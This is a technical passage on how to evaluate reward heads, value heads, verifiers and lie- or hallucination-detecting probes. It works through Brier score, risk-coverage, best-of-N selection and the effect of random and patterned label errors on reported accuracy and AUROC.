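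Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores, which matters when several answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests this with questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A head that gives "red" 5, "green" 1 and "brown" 0 passes the first check but fails the second.

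### Squared error for value heads

The natural metric for a value head is the error its training minimises, which is the mean squared difference between its estimate and the return (the total reward that followed). If the return is always 0 or 1, this is the Brier score.

Even a perfect value head makes errors, because the return depends partly on chance. If a model at some token has a 70% chance of getting a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0, the best estimate is 0.7, with an expected squared error of 0.21. A head that outputs 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.22, of which 0.21 is due to chance.

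Explained variance compares the error with that of always guessing the average return:

explained variance = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the returns

Suppose half of all texts lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The returns have a variance of 0.21, and a head that predicts the correct probability for each text has a mean squared error of 0.17. Its explained variance is 0.19, although no head given the same texts could do better. A researcher can reduce the noise by sampling many continuations from the same token and comparing the head's output with their average return. With 30 continuations, the variance due to chance in the first example falls from 0.21 to 0.007.

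Averaging the error over tokens can also mislead. The outcome is often nearly settled late in a response, so a head can have a low average error and still predict poorly near the start, where a developer might want to stop a failing attempt. If the reward comes only at the end, all the tokens in a response share the same return, so a 1,000-token response provides only one outcome to test against. A value head's target also depends on the model that generated the responses. Further training changes that model's chance of success, so an accurate head can become inaccurate even if its own weights don't change.

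### Risk and coverage when a head may abstain

A correctness head can let a system withhold answers that are probably wrong. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and a risk-coverage curve shows what happens to risk. Take ten answers, sorted by the head's score:

| Score of the last answer accepted | Correct? | Coverage | Risk |
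|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.90 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.80 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.70 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.60 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | no | 70% | 29% |
| 0.40 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.30 | no | 90% | 33% |
| 0.20 | no | 100% | 40% |

A developer who tolerates a risk of 20% can answer 60% of the questions. Answering only 40% would increase the risk, because the wrong answer at 0.80 would then make up a quarter of the answers given. With so few answers, the dips in the curve are mostly due to chance.

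The area under the curve, computed here as the average of the ten risks, is 0.19. Random scores would give 0.40 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 0.11. The area can't fall to zero, because at full coverage the system has to give the four wrong answers too. This makes areas hard to compare between models. A model that is right 90% of the time would have an area of about 0.10 with random confidence scores, which is better than the 0.11 for a perfect head on the model above.

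*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) gives some measured points on such curves. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, built a "decision model" that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities. It is based on Qwen3.8-27B, with a trained head that reads the last hidden state. They asked it whether other models' answers were correct, for 1,024 answers from each of five benchmarks. The table shows what happens if a developer accepts only answers that score above 0.9 before any rescaling.

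| Benchmark | Risk at full coverage | Coverage above 0.9 | Risk above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64% | 12.5% | 13% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 52% | 21.9% | 6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50% | 19.2% | 9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 61% | 4.8% | 24% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 40% | 47.6% | 26% |

A calibrated head would have a risk below 10% in every row. On code, the head accepted nearly half the answers, and a quarter of those were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't spot every failure on a hidden test. The GPQA figure comes from only 49 answers, so it is imprecise.

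A single score for a system that can abstain has to include a penalty for wrong answers. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports accuracy for its maths verifiers with abstention switched off, and a separate honesty score. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, honesty was −13.3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and −26.7 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy can't be negative, so the honesty score must subtract points for errors. The larger verifier scored higher on the MATH500 benchmark (78.0 against 71.6) but slightly lower overall (31.3 against 32.7).

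### Picking the best of N answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question and the system keeps the one that the head scores highest. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of questions for which the kept answer is right. It depends only on which answer the head ranks first, while pairwise accuracy gives every pair of answers the same weight.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, four right and 12 wrong, which makes 48 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Head A ranks one wrong answer first and the four right ones next, so it orders 44 pairs correctly (92%), but its top-ranked answer is wrong. Head B ranks the right answers 1st, 8th, 10th and 12th, so it orders only 27 pairs correctly (56%), but its top-ranked answer is right.

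A head can rank answers accurately overall and still often fail to pick the right one. Agnihotri and Kapoor used their decision model as the reward for training a small Qwen model on maths problems, sampling eight answers per problem. Over all 25,600 samples, the decision model separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.956. When only one of the eight answers was right, it gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picks.

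A head with an AUROC of 0.956 should get a better result. If the right answer beat each of the seven wrong ones 95.6% of the time, it would lose 7 × 0.044 = 0.31 comparisons per problem on average and so come first at least 69% of the time. The shortcut described in the first section probably explains the gap. The AUROC pools all the problems, so a head can raise it just by recognising the easy ones, and in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong.

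Selecting the highest-scoring answer can also spoil calibration. Suppose a model always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half. A head gives 0.9 to 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and 0.1 to the rest. If the model writes one answer per question, the head is perfectly calibrated. If it writes 16 and only the top-scoring one is kept, each unsolvable question has a 1 − 0.9^16 = 81% chance of at least one wrong answer scoring 0.9. Nearly every solvable question also has an answer that scores 0.9, so only about 1 / 1.81 = 55% of the kept answers with that score are right. This is a good reason to compute ECE and the Brier score on the selected answers alone, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does.

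Best-of-N accuracy also depends on the model that writes the answers. No head can pick a right answer if all N are wrong, and any head scores well if nearly all are right. A useful report therefore includes the accuracy of a random pick and of an oracle that chooses a right answer whenever there is one.

### When better preference accuracy doesn't help selection

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear reward heads on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text. The heads learned to score an image's real caption above an altered copy, such as one that calls a red fence blue. Each head works like a linear probe with mean pooling at an intermediate layer, and has only 2,048 weights on the smallest model.

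These heads did well on preference benchmarks. The head on the 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o. But heads with similar accuracy on one benchmark could have different strengths. Two heads trained on separate parts of the data scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the first judged 72.0% of hallucination pairs and 63.4% of reasoning pairs correctly, while the second judged 78.4% and 56.8% correctly.

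For best-of-16 selection, Li and colleagues used 500 hard questions about photographs, with answers from either the 2-billion-parameter (2B) or the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model.

| Method of picking from 16 answers | Accuracy, answers by 2B | Accuracy, answers by 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Most common answer | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Most probable answer according to the untrained 2B model | 71.4% | 76.0% |
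| Head on the 2B model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Head on the 8B model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Oracle | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The head on the 8B model had higher preference accuracy than the other head, about 66% against 60% on Multimodal RewardBench's main categories, but it was 3.6 points worse at picking from the 8B model's answers. It was slightly better at picking from the 2B model's answers, though Li and colleagues treat those differences as noise. The heads clearly beat the majority vote only where the generator was often confidently wrong. Even there, the better head had no significant advantage over the untrained 2B model's own probabilities.

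Captioning tests provide stronger evidence that a head with higher preference accuracy can be worse at selecting answers. Li and colleagues measured the share of captions that mention an object missing from the photograph. Across four tests, this share was 35–40% for the generator's default caption and 38–41% for the caption picked by the 8B head, while an oracle could have reached 6–9%. They then trained a new head on 3,462 pairs of the generators' own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checks. The new head was less accurate on VL-RewardBench than the one it replaced (61.5% against 67.9%), but its picks reduced the share of captions with a missing object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the default caption (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1).

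The automatic check that measured the result also supplied some of the training labels, so the gain shows only that the captions mentioned certain absent objects less often, not that they were better overall. The best-of-16 experiments also used only one random seed per head.

Another test by Li and colleagues helps explain the failure. They copied real captions, put a single error in each copy, and added the copies to the candidates. Every scorer scored the original higher than its altered copy at least 93% of the time, but the captions it picked were no more truthful. An error lowered a caption's score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in the pool, and differences in wording between two independently written captions can easily change the score by more than that.

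Results on RewardBench 2, however, suggest that more accurate reward models are also better at picking from many answers. In this benchmark, a reward model must find the one right answer among four, which is already a small selection task with a chance level of 25%. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one pick from 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the selection tasks had a correlation of 0.87. An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that more accurate reward models gave larger best-of-N gains on code and maths.

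The two sets of results are compatible. The 113 models covered a wide range of quality, and a strong correlation over a wide range is weak evidence of which of two similar models is better. Malik and colleagues' selection test also used answers from only one generator, whereas the ranking of Li and colleagues' heads changed with the generator. A benchmark can reasonably narrow the choice to a few heads, but a developer should compare those heads on answers from the model they will score.

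The link between benchmark scores and results is weaker when a reward head is used to train a model. Malik and colleagues trained models using 17 different reward models. Those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, provided they came from the same model family as the model being trained and had been trained on similar prompts. Top-scoring reward models built on a different starting model often gave no improvement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

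### Separating the features from the head

One evaluator may beat another because its head is better or because its activations contain more usable information. Agnihotri and Kapoor separated these explanations by training new heads, with the same labels, on the activations of both their decision model and its base model. Their main test was PPE, where the head gives the probability that a single answer is correct. About 47% of the answers were correct, so always predicting that rate would give a Brier score of 0.249.

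Reading the probability from the base model's next-token output gave 0.217. Training a new head on the base model's activations improved this to 0.198, and training one on the decision model's activations improved it to 0.177. Roughly half of the decision model's advantage therefore came from the trained head and half from its activations. The table gives the results on all four benchmarks. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the questions take different forms.

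| Brier score (lower is better) | PPE | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, new head | 0.198 | 0.366 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
| Decision model, new head | 0.177 | 0.322 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
| Decision model, original head with Platt scaling | 0.179 | 0.328 | 0.157 | 0.212 |
| Skywork reward model with Platt scaling | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

On PPE, the decision model's original head was almost as good as a new one, so further work on the head would help little there. The Skywork reward model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, was worse than the decision model at judging whether a single answer was correct but far better on the two preference benchmarks. Refitting the decision model's head did not make it match Skywork on those benchmarks.

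The experiment trained heads on at most 1,600 labels, so it may have missed information in the base model's activations that takes more labels to extract. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. But Li and colleagues' experiments also indicate that the activations matter. On a 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head from the last layer to the sixth from the top raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On the 2-billion-parameter model, changing the loss, the order of the training pairs or the number of training steps moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

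### Detecting an error and predicting a wrong answer

A head's score also means little unless the reader knows exactly what outcome the head predicts. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. They trained linear probes to distinguish these altered contexts from clean ones. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.985 across five model configurations with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and above 0.91 on kinds of error that were absent from their training data.

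The researchers then used the same probes to predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. AUROCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.53. The probes had learned to tell altered contexts from unaltered ones, and every context in this test was altered. A probe trained directly to predict wrong final answers might have done better.

For the second outcome, the study counts a case as positive only if the model answered correctly with the clean context and wrongly with the altered one. Problems that the model got wrong both times count as negatives, even though the final answer is wrong. There were many of these, because accuracy on clean problems was mostly 23–31%.

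Positive cases were therefore scarce. The figures for one configuration, Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning, are consistent with 25 correct answers on 86 clean problems, so at most 25 cases could be positive. Even if all 25 were positive, random scores would often give an AUROC anywhere between 0.37 and 0.63. The results rule out a strong predictor of this outcome but not a weak one.

Goel and colleagues also used the probe for a form of best-of-N selection. When the probe detected an error, the model wrote four versions of the next step and the system kept the one with the lowest error score. On 65 altered problems, this corrected four of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. When the model redid the previous step instead, it corrected 21 wrong answers and made 16 right answers wrong.

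## How much do random label errors change a reported score?

The scores discussed so far mostly treat the reference label as correct. Wrong labels in the test set change a probe's reported score without changing the probe, while wrong labels in the training set change the probe itself, so it may do worse even on a perfectly labelled test set.

The simplest model of label errors is symmetric noise, in which every label has the same chance r of being wrong. With class-dependent noise, the chance depends only on an item's true class. For instance, annotators might miss a random 20% of lies but never label an honest reply as a lie. Under both models, a probe scores mislabelled lies like any other lies. This no longer holds if the labels and the probe tend to be wrong about the same replies.

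### Accuracy when 5% of the labels are wrong

With two classes, a verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If a is the probe's true accuracy and the noise is symmetric, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

A probe that is right 95% of the time, tested on labels that are wrong 5% of the time, scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Its apparent error rate is 9.5%, and half of those apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. A perfect probe would score 95% on this test.

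Solving for a gives the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − r) / (1 − 2r)

Here the true accuracy is (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.95. This calculation requires knowing r, which usually takes an audit sample. If only 3% of the labels were wrong, the same measured accuracy would mean a true accuracy of 93.1%.

The formula also implies that, apart from sampling error, no probe can score above 1 − r if its errors are independent of the label errors. If a probe does score higher, either the estimate of r is too high or the probe has reproduced some of the wrong labels.

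### AUROC depends on how pure each labelled class is

AUROC compares items labelled positive with items labelled negative. Let c_P be the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and c_N the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that

measured AUROC = (1 − c_P − c_N) × true AUROC + (c_P + c_N) / 2

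Suppose the true AUROC is 0.98 and 5% of the items in each labelled class are mislabelled at random. Consider all pairs of one item labelled positive and one labelled negative. In 90.25% of pairs, both labels are right, and the item labelled positive scores higher 98% of the time. In 0.25%, both labels are wrong, and it scores higher only 2% of the time. In the other 9.5%, one label is wrong, so both items really belong to the same class and the chance is 50%. The reported AUROC is therefore 0.9025 × 0.98 + 0.0025 × 0.02 + 0.095 × 0.5 = 0.932.

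Random label errors multiply the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − c_P − c_N, which here reduces it from 0.48 to 0.432. Dividing the measured distance by this factor and adding 0.5 gives the true AUROC.

The shares c_P and c_N equal the chance that a label is flipped when the noise is symmetric and half the test set is positive, but they can differ greatly from it when positives are rare. For example, if a test set has 10,000 replies, 400 of them lies, and 5% of the labels in each class are flipped, then 20 lies are labelled honest and 480 honest replies are labelled as lies. Of the 860 replies labelled as lies, 56% are really honest, while only 0.2% of the replies labelled honest are lies. The factor falls to 0.44, and an AUROC of 0.98 would be measured as 0.71.

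The table shows how the same 5% of flipped labels affects the measured scores of the example probe, which has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%.

| | 50% lies, correct labels | 50% lies, 5% flipped | 4% lies, correct labels | 4% lies, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 94% | 90% | 40% | 41% |
| TPR | 80% | 76% | 80% | 38% |
| FPR | 5% | 8.8% | 5% | 5.2% |
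| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

When lies are rare, accuracy falls by about four points, but the measured TPR is less than half the true one. The probe correctly leaves most of the 480 honest replies mislabelled as lies unflagged, and each counts as a missed lie. A researcher with little time for checking labels should therefore start with the replies labelled as lies. In this example, rechecking those 860 labels would find 480 of the 500 errors.

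If c_P and c_N are known, the true rates at a given threshold follow from the measured ones:

TPR = [(1 − c_N) × measured TPR − c_P × measured FPR] / (1 − c_P − c_N)

FPR = [(1 − c_P) × measured FPR − c_N × measured TPR] / (1 − c_P − c_N)

### When noise changes which probe looks better

Youden's J shrinks by the same factor as the distance of AUROC from 0.5. Neither measure changes the order of two probes, apart from chance, as long as the noise depends only on the true class. Accuracy has this property when the noise is symmetric, but it can lose it when one class has more errors. Suppose half the replies are lies and annotators overlook 20% of them:

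| | Probe C | Probe D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 70% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 82.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 77% | 78.5% |
| Measured balanced accuracy | 79% | 77% |

Probe C catches more of the lies the annotators overlooked, and each catch counts as a false alarm. These false alarms put Probe D ahead on accuracy, but balanced accuracy still favours Probe C. Menon and colleagues prove that, among weighted sums of the FPR and the miss rate, only one with equal weights keeps a fixed straight-line relation to its true value for every c_P and c_N.

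### Why metrics at a low FPR suffer most

Suppose a probe scores every lie above every honest reply, but 2% of the replies labelled honest are really lies. Among 10,000 replies labelled honest, the 200 hidden lies have the highest scores. An FPR limit of 1% allows the probe to flag 100 of these replies, so the threshold falls in the middle of the hidden lies. Because the hidden lies score like any others, half of all lies fall below the threshold. The probe's measured TPR at 1% FPR is therefore only 50%, although it separates lies from honest replies perfectly and its measured AUROC is 0.99. If 5% of the replies labelled honest were lies, the measured TPR would be 20%.

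The true FPR at this threshold is zero, and a lower threshold could catch every lie without raising any false alarms. Wrong labels in the test set only make the probe look worse than it is, but wrong labels in the set used to choose the threshold will lead the developer to deploy one that misses half the lies.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied hidden positives in the threshold-setting set. Writing t for the FPR limit, they prove that

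true FPR ≤ t − [hidden positives / (true negatives + 1)] × (1 − t − share of hidden positives at or below the threshold)

In the example, this gives 0.01 − (200 / 9,801) × (0.99 − 0.5), which is almost exactly zero. The bound stays below the limit as long as the hidden positives tend to score higher than the rest of the set. If they score unusually low, they can lower the threshold and raise the FPR above the limit.

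They then measured the loss with images. The negatives were photographs from one collection, and the positives came from six others. The detector used features from a pretrained image network, much as a probe uses activations. The table shows the averages for an FPR limit of 1%. Detections are given relative to those at the threshold from the uncleaned set.

| Positives hidden among the threshold-setting data | True FPR, uncleaned | Detections, all hidden positives removed | Detections, 50 highest scores checked |
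|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times | 1.52 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times | 1.79 times |

Checking the 50 highest-scoring items and removing only the confirmed positives recovered most of the loss. Deleting the highest-scoring items without checking them also removed difficult negatives, which raised the FPR to 3.6% with 5% hidden positives. When 50 randomly chosen and checked items were used as a clean set, the detector detected no positives, because 50 negatives are too few to set a threshold for a 1% limit.

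### Correcting the threshold without checking labels

A developer who knows the noise rates can instead correct the FPR at every possible threshold and then choose one. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method, which uses the same relation as the formula above to estimate how far the measured FPR exceeds the true one and lowers the threshold accordingly.

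One test of a threshold corrected for label noise used 4,601 emails, with training labels flipped so that 5% of each labelled class was wrong. The aim was to keep the false positive rate, the share of legitimate emails marked as spam, below 10% with 90% confidence, so up to 10% of runs could exceed the limit. With logistic regression, the method used for linear probes, the uncorrected threshold never exceeded the limit in 1,000 runs but missed 27.2% of the spam. The corrected threshold missed 20.5% and exceeded the limit in 8.2% of runs.

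The correction used the exact noise rates in that test, but a simulation shows how it performs with incorrect ones. The true contamination was again 5% in each labelled class, and the limit was allowed to fail in 10% of runs.

| Contamination assumed | Runs over the FPR limit | Positives missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

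These figures are for 2,000 training items per labelled class. With 200 per class, assuming a noise rate of 7% broke the limit in 13.6% of runs, so the mistaken assumption did more harm with more data. Small samples require a wide safety margin, which hides the error in the assumed rate. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend a deliberately low estimate of the noise, because an unbiased estimate will often be too high.

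The noise rates can't be determined from the noisy data alone. If 5% of the replies labelled as lies get low scores, those labels may be wrong, or they may be right and those lies may look like honest replies. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that different noise rates can produce exactly the same observed data. The paper therefore assumes that the log-odds of the true class are a weighted sum of known features, as in logistic regression. This makes the rates recoverable, provided that the features aren't redundant and the noise depends only on the true class.

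Menon and colleagues instead assume that some items are certainly positive and others certainly negative. If annotators overlook 20% of lies, even the most obvious lie has only an 80% chance of being labelled as one. The flip rate is then one minus the highest probability predicted by a model of the noisy labels. However, the model has to be flexible enough for its predictions to level off at 80%. A linear probe's score can approach 1 whatever the noise, so it can't be used this way.

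### A calibrated probe can look overconfident

Suppose a perfectly calibrated lie detector scores a group of replies at 0.9. With 5% symmetric noise, the share of them labelled as lies is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Writing r_P for the chance that a positive is mislabelled and r_N for the chance that a negative is, the general formula is

share labelled positive = r_N + (1 − r_P − r_N) × true share

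If 5% of labels are flipped at random, a calibrated probe that scores half its replies 0.9 and the other half 0.1 will have a measured ECE of 0.04 instead of 0. The distortion matters most for rare behaviour, where most scores are close to zero. Replies with a score of 0.01 will be labelled "lie" 5.9% of the time, almost six times the expected 1%.

Rescaling the probe on these labels would make it worse. With enough data, isotonic regression would raise a score of 0.01 to 0.059. In traffic with 4% lies, the rescaled scores would give an estimate of 8.6%. A developer who knows the flip rates can avoid this by subtracting r_N from each observed share and dividing the result by 1 − r_P − r_N before fitting the rescaling.

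The Brier score has the same problem. A perfect probe that gives every lie 1 and every honest reply 0 has a Brier score of 0.05 on labels with 5% noise. If it gave 0.95 and 0.05 instead, its score would improve to 0.0475, because 95% of lies and 5% of honest replies are labeled as lies. Log loss is worse, since a single wrong label makes the perfect probe's loss infinite.

### What wrong training labels do to a probe

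Training on noisy labels can still produce a good ranking. By the calibration formula, a reply that is more likely to be a lie is also more likely to be labeled "lie", as long as r_P + r_N is below 1. A model that learned the noisy probabilities exactly would therefore rank replies in the best possible order.

The model's probabilities would still be wrong. If annotators overlook 20% of lies, a reply with a 50% chance of being a lie has a 40% chance of being labelled as one. A threshold of 0.5 on the model's output would flag only replies with more than a 62.5% chance of being lies. The threshold that maximizes true accuracy is (1 − r_P + r_N) / 2, which is 0.4 here and 0.5 when the noise is symmetric. A test set with the same noise wouldn't expose the problem, because the model would look perfectly calibrated on it.

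These results assume unlimited data and a model that can represent the noisy probabilities. A linear probe can't always represent these probabilities, because they level off above 0 and below 1. Menon and colleagues used a small neural network in their experiments for this reason. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe trained on noisy labels will find the best direction.

With limited data, noise also makes the correct ranking harder to find. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives a bound on how far a trained model's ranking falls short of the best available one. Noise divides this bound by 1 − c_P − c_N, which is 0.44 when 5% of labels are flipped and 4% of replies are lies. Since sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, restoring the bound would take about five times as much data. *Weakly Supervised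 AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that training for AUROC tends towards the right ranking without knowledge of the noise rates, but that impure labels still affect learning from finite data. A probe with more weights than training examples can also fit the wrong labels exactly.

Menon and colleagues flipped training labels at random and tested on clean ones. When they flipped 20% of positives and 40% of negatives, AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 on spam emails and from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten digits. On the emails, the error rate averaged over the two classes changed more than AUROC, rising from 6.9% to 10.5%. Such heavy noise harmed the ranking surprisingly little, but these datasets have far fewer input features than a language model's activations.

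### How often test labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) carried out an early audit of test labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels, then had five crowd workers review each one, or each of a sample in the two largest datasets. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average, with rates from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick drawings. The true rates are probably higher because the models missed some errors. For the image dataset ImageNet, the first estimate was 6%, but an expert review that included images the models had not flagged suggested about 20%.

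Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged but reversed their ranking on the mislabelled items. On those items, NASNet fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if the share of mislabelled items rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

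Part of this reversal may come from how Northcutt and colleagues found the errors. They used ResNet-50's predictions to pick images whose labels looked wrong and to propose the alternative labels, which favours models that make similar predictions. But errors unrelated to an image's content would not help larger models match the wrong labels, and they conclude that most of the errors were systematic.

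Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 labels in a benchmark for classifying scanned documents and found about 10.5% of them wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. If these errors were independent of the models' predictions, a perfect model would score about 89.5%. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, so the models must have reproduced many of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which gives a model one way to learn the wrong labels.

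The same check is possible for probes. Human reviewers disagreed with 13.3% of the labels in McKenzie and colleagues' data on high-stakes conversations. If that rate held in their test sets, where half the examples are positive, and every disagreement were an independent label error, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of about 0.87. Their probe averaged about 0.92, so some of the disagreements are probably reviewers' mistakes, or label errors that the probe also makes.

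## What happens when label errors follow a pattern?

A probe is often more likely to fail on a mislabelled item than on any other, because whatever confused the labeller can also confuse the probe. The random-error formulas assume that this doesn't happen.

### When the probe and the label are both wrong

Let e be the probe's true error rate, r the share of labels that are wrong, and c the share of items on which both are wrong. The verdict and the label are both wrong on c of the items and both right on 1 − e − r + c, because subtracting e and r removes the shared errors twice. With two classes they match in both cases, so

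measured accuracy = 1 − e − r + 2c

True accuracy is 1 − e, so measured accuracy exceeds it by 2c − r. Measured accuracy is therefore too high when the probe errs on more than half of the mislabelled items. If the probe's errors are independent of the label errors, c = e × r and the formula reduces to the one for random noise.

Suppose an automatic grader supplies the labels and is right 90% of the time. The table shows how four probes would score.

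| | True accuracy | Share of mislabelled items the probe also gets wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect probe | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Probe E | 96% | 10% | 88% |
| Probe F | 92% | 60% | 94% |
| Exact copy of the grader | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The copy has the lowest true accuracy and the highest score. Probe F makes twice as many real errors as Probe E but scores six points higher. Adding test items would make these scores more precise without correcting them.

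The same reasoning can put an upper limit on a published model's true accuracy. If the test labels in Larson and Leach's document benchmark are wrong as often as its labels overall (10.5%), only 89.5% of them are correct. The model with the best published accuracy matches 98.8% of the test labels, so at least 9.3% of its answers repeat wrong labels, and its true accuracy is at most 90.7%.

But a probe can score suspiciously high without sharing the labelers' errors. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes probes on the activations of language models that judge which of two responses is better. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, a probe matched the human labels 75.6% of the time, although two people agreed only 64.6% of the time. The paper points out that agreement between people doesn't limit how accurate a probe can be against one set of labels. If two people each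 pick the better response 77% of the time and err independently, they agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of pairs. A perfect probe would then match either person's labels 77% of the time, so a probe could reach 75.6% without reproducing their errors.

### How answer length biases both labels and scores

The clearest evidence of shared errors comes from research on detecting false answers (hallucinations). Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They usually use the F1 version and often count an answer as correct if it scores above a threshold such as 0.3.

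Suppose the reference answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris". The answer "It is Paris" has one matching word out of three, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination.

Some detectors also respond to length. One common method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of error. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the short answer gets 0.73 and the long one 0.53. The detector and the label then both mark the longer answer as wrong, and the evaluation counts this as a detected hallucination.

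Label errors that follow a pattern can make a useless detector look useful. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are long, and half of the answers of each length are wrong. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a detector that outputs only the length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader's only error is to mark 60% of the correct long answers as wrong, 62% of the answers it marks as wrong are long, against 29% of those it marks as correct. The length detector's measured AUROC rises to 0.66. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured at 0.73, so its lead over the length detector shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.07.

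Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that this can happen with any feature that affects both the label errors and the scores. If the errors tend to mark answers that a detector is confident about as correct, its AUROC is too high, and if they tend to mark those answers as incorrect, it is too low. The size of the distortion differs between detectors, so it can change their ranking. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) likewise notes that errors related to the score can shift results in either direction.

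Santilli and colleagues then tested eight detection methods on four models and four question sets, and found that changing only the grader changed the methods' ranking. Measuring an answer's length was competitive when the grader compared words or text embeddings, but came last when a language model graded the answers.

The methods included logistic-regression probes, which could learn a grader's mistakes from their training labels. The researchers trained one version on a language model's grades and another on those of a ROUGE variant. How the probes compared with two probability-based methods varied greatly with the grader used in the test.

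*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared ROUGE-L labels with grades from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives AUROCs for four detectors on Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. Perplexity uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. Eigenscore (the measure behind INSIDE) and eRank use the model's internal states. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers.

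| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first. The paper gives perplexity's drop as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%, but perplexity lost about three quarters of its margin over chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets, changing the grader to GPT-4o-mini lowered the scores of three of the six detectors and raised the rest.

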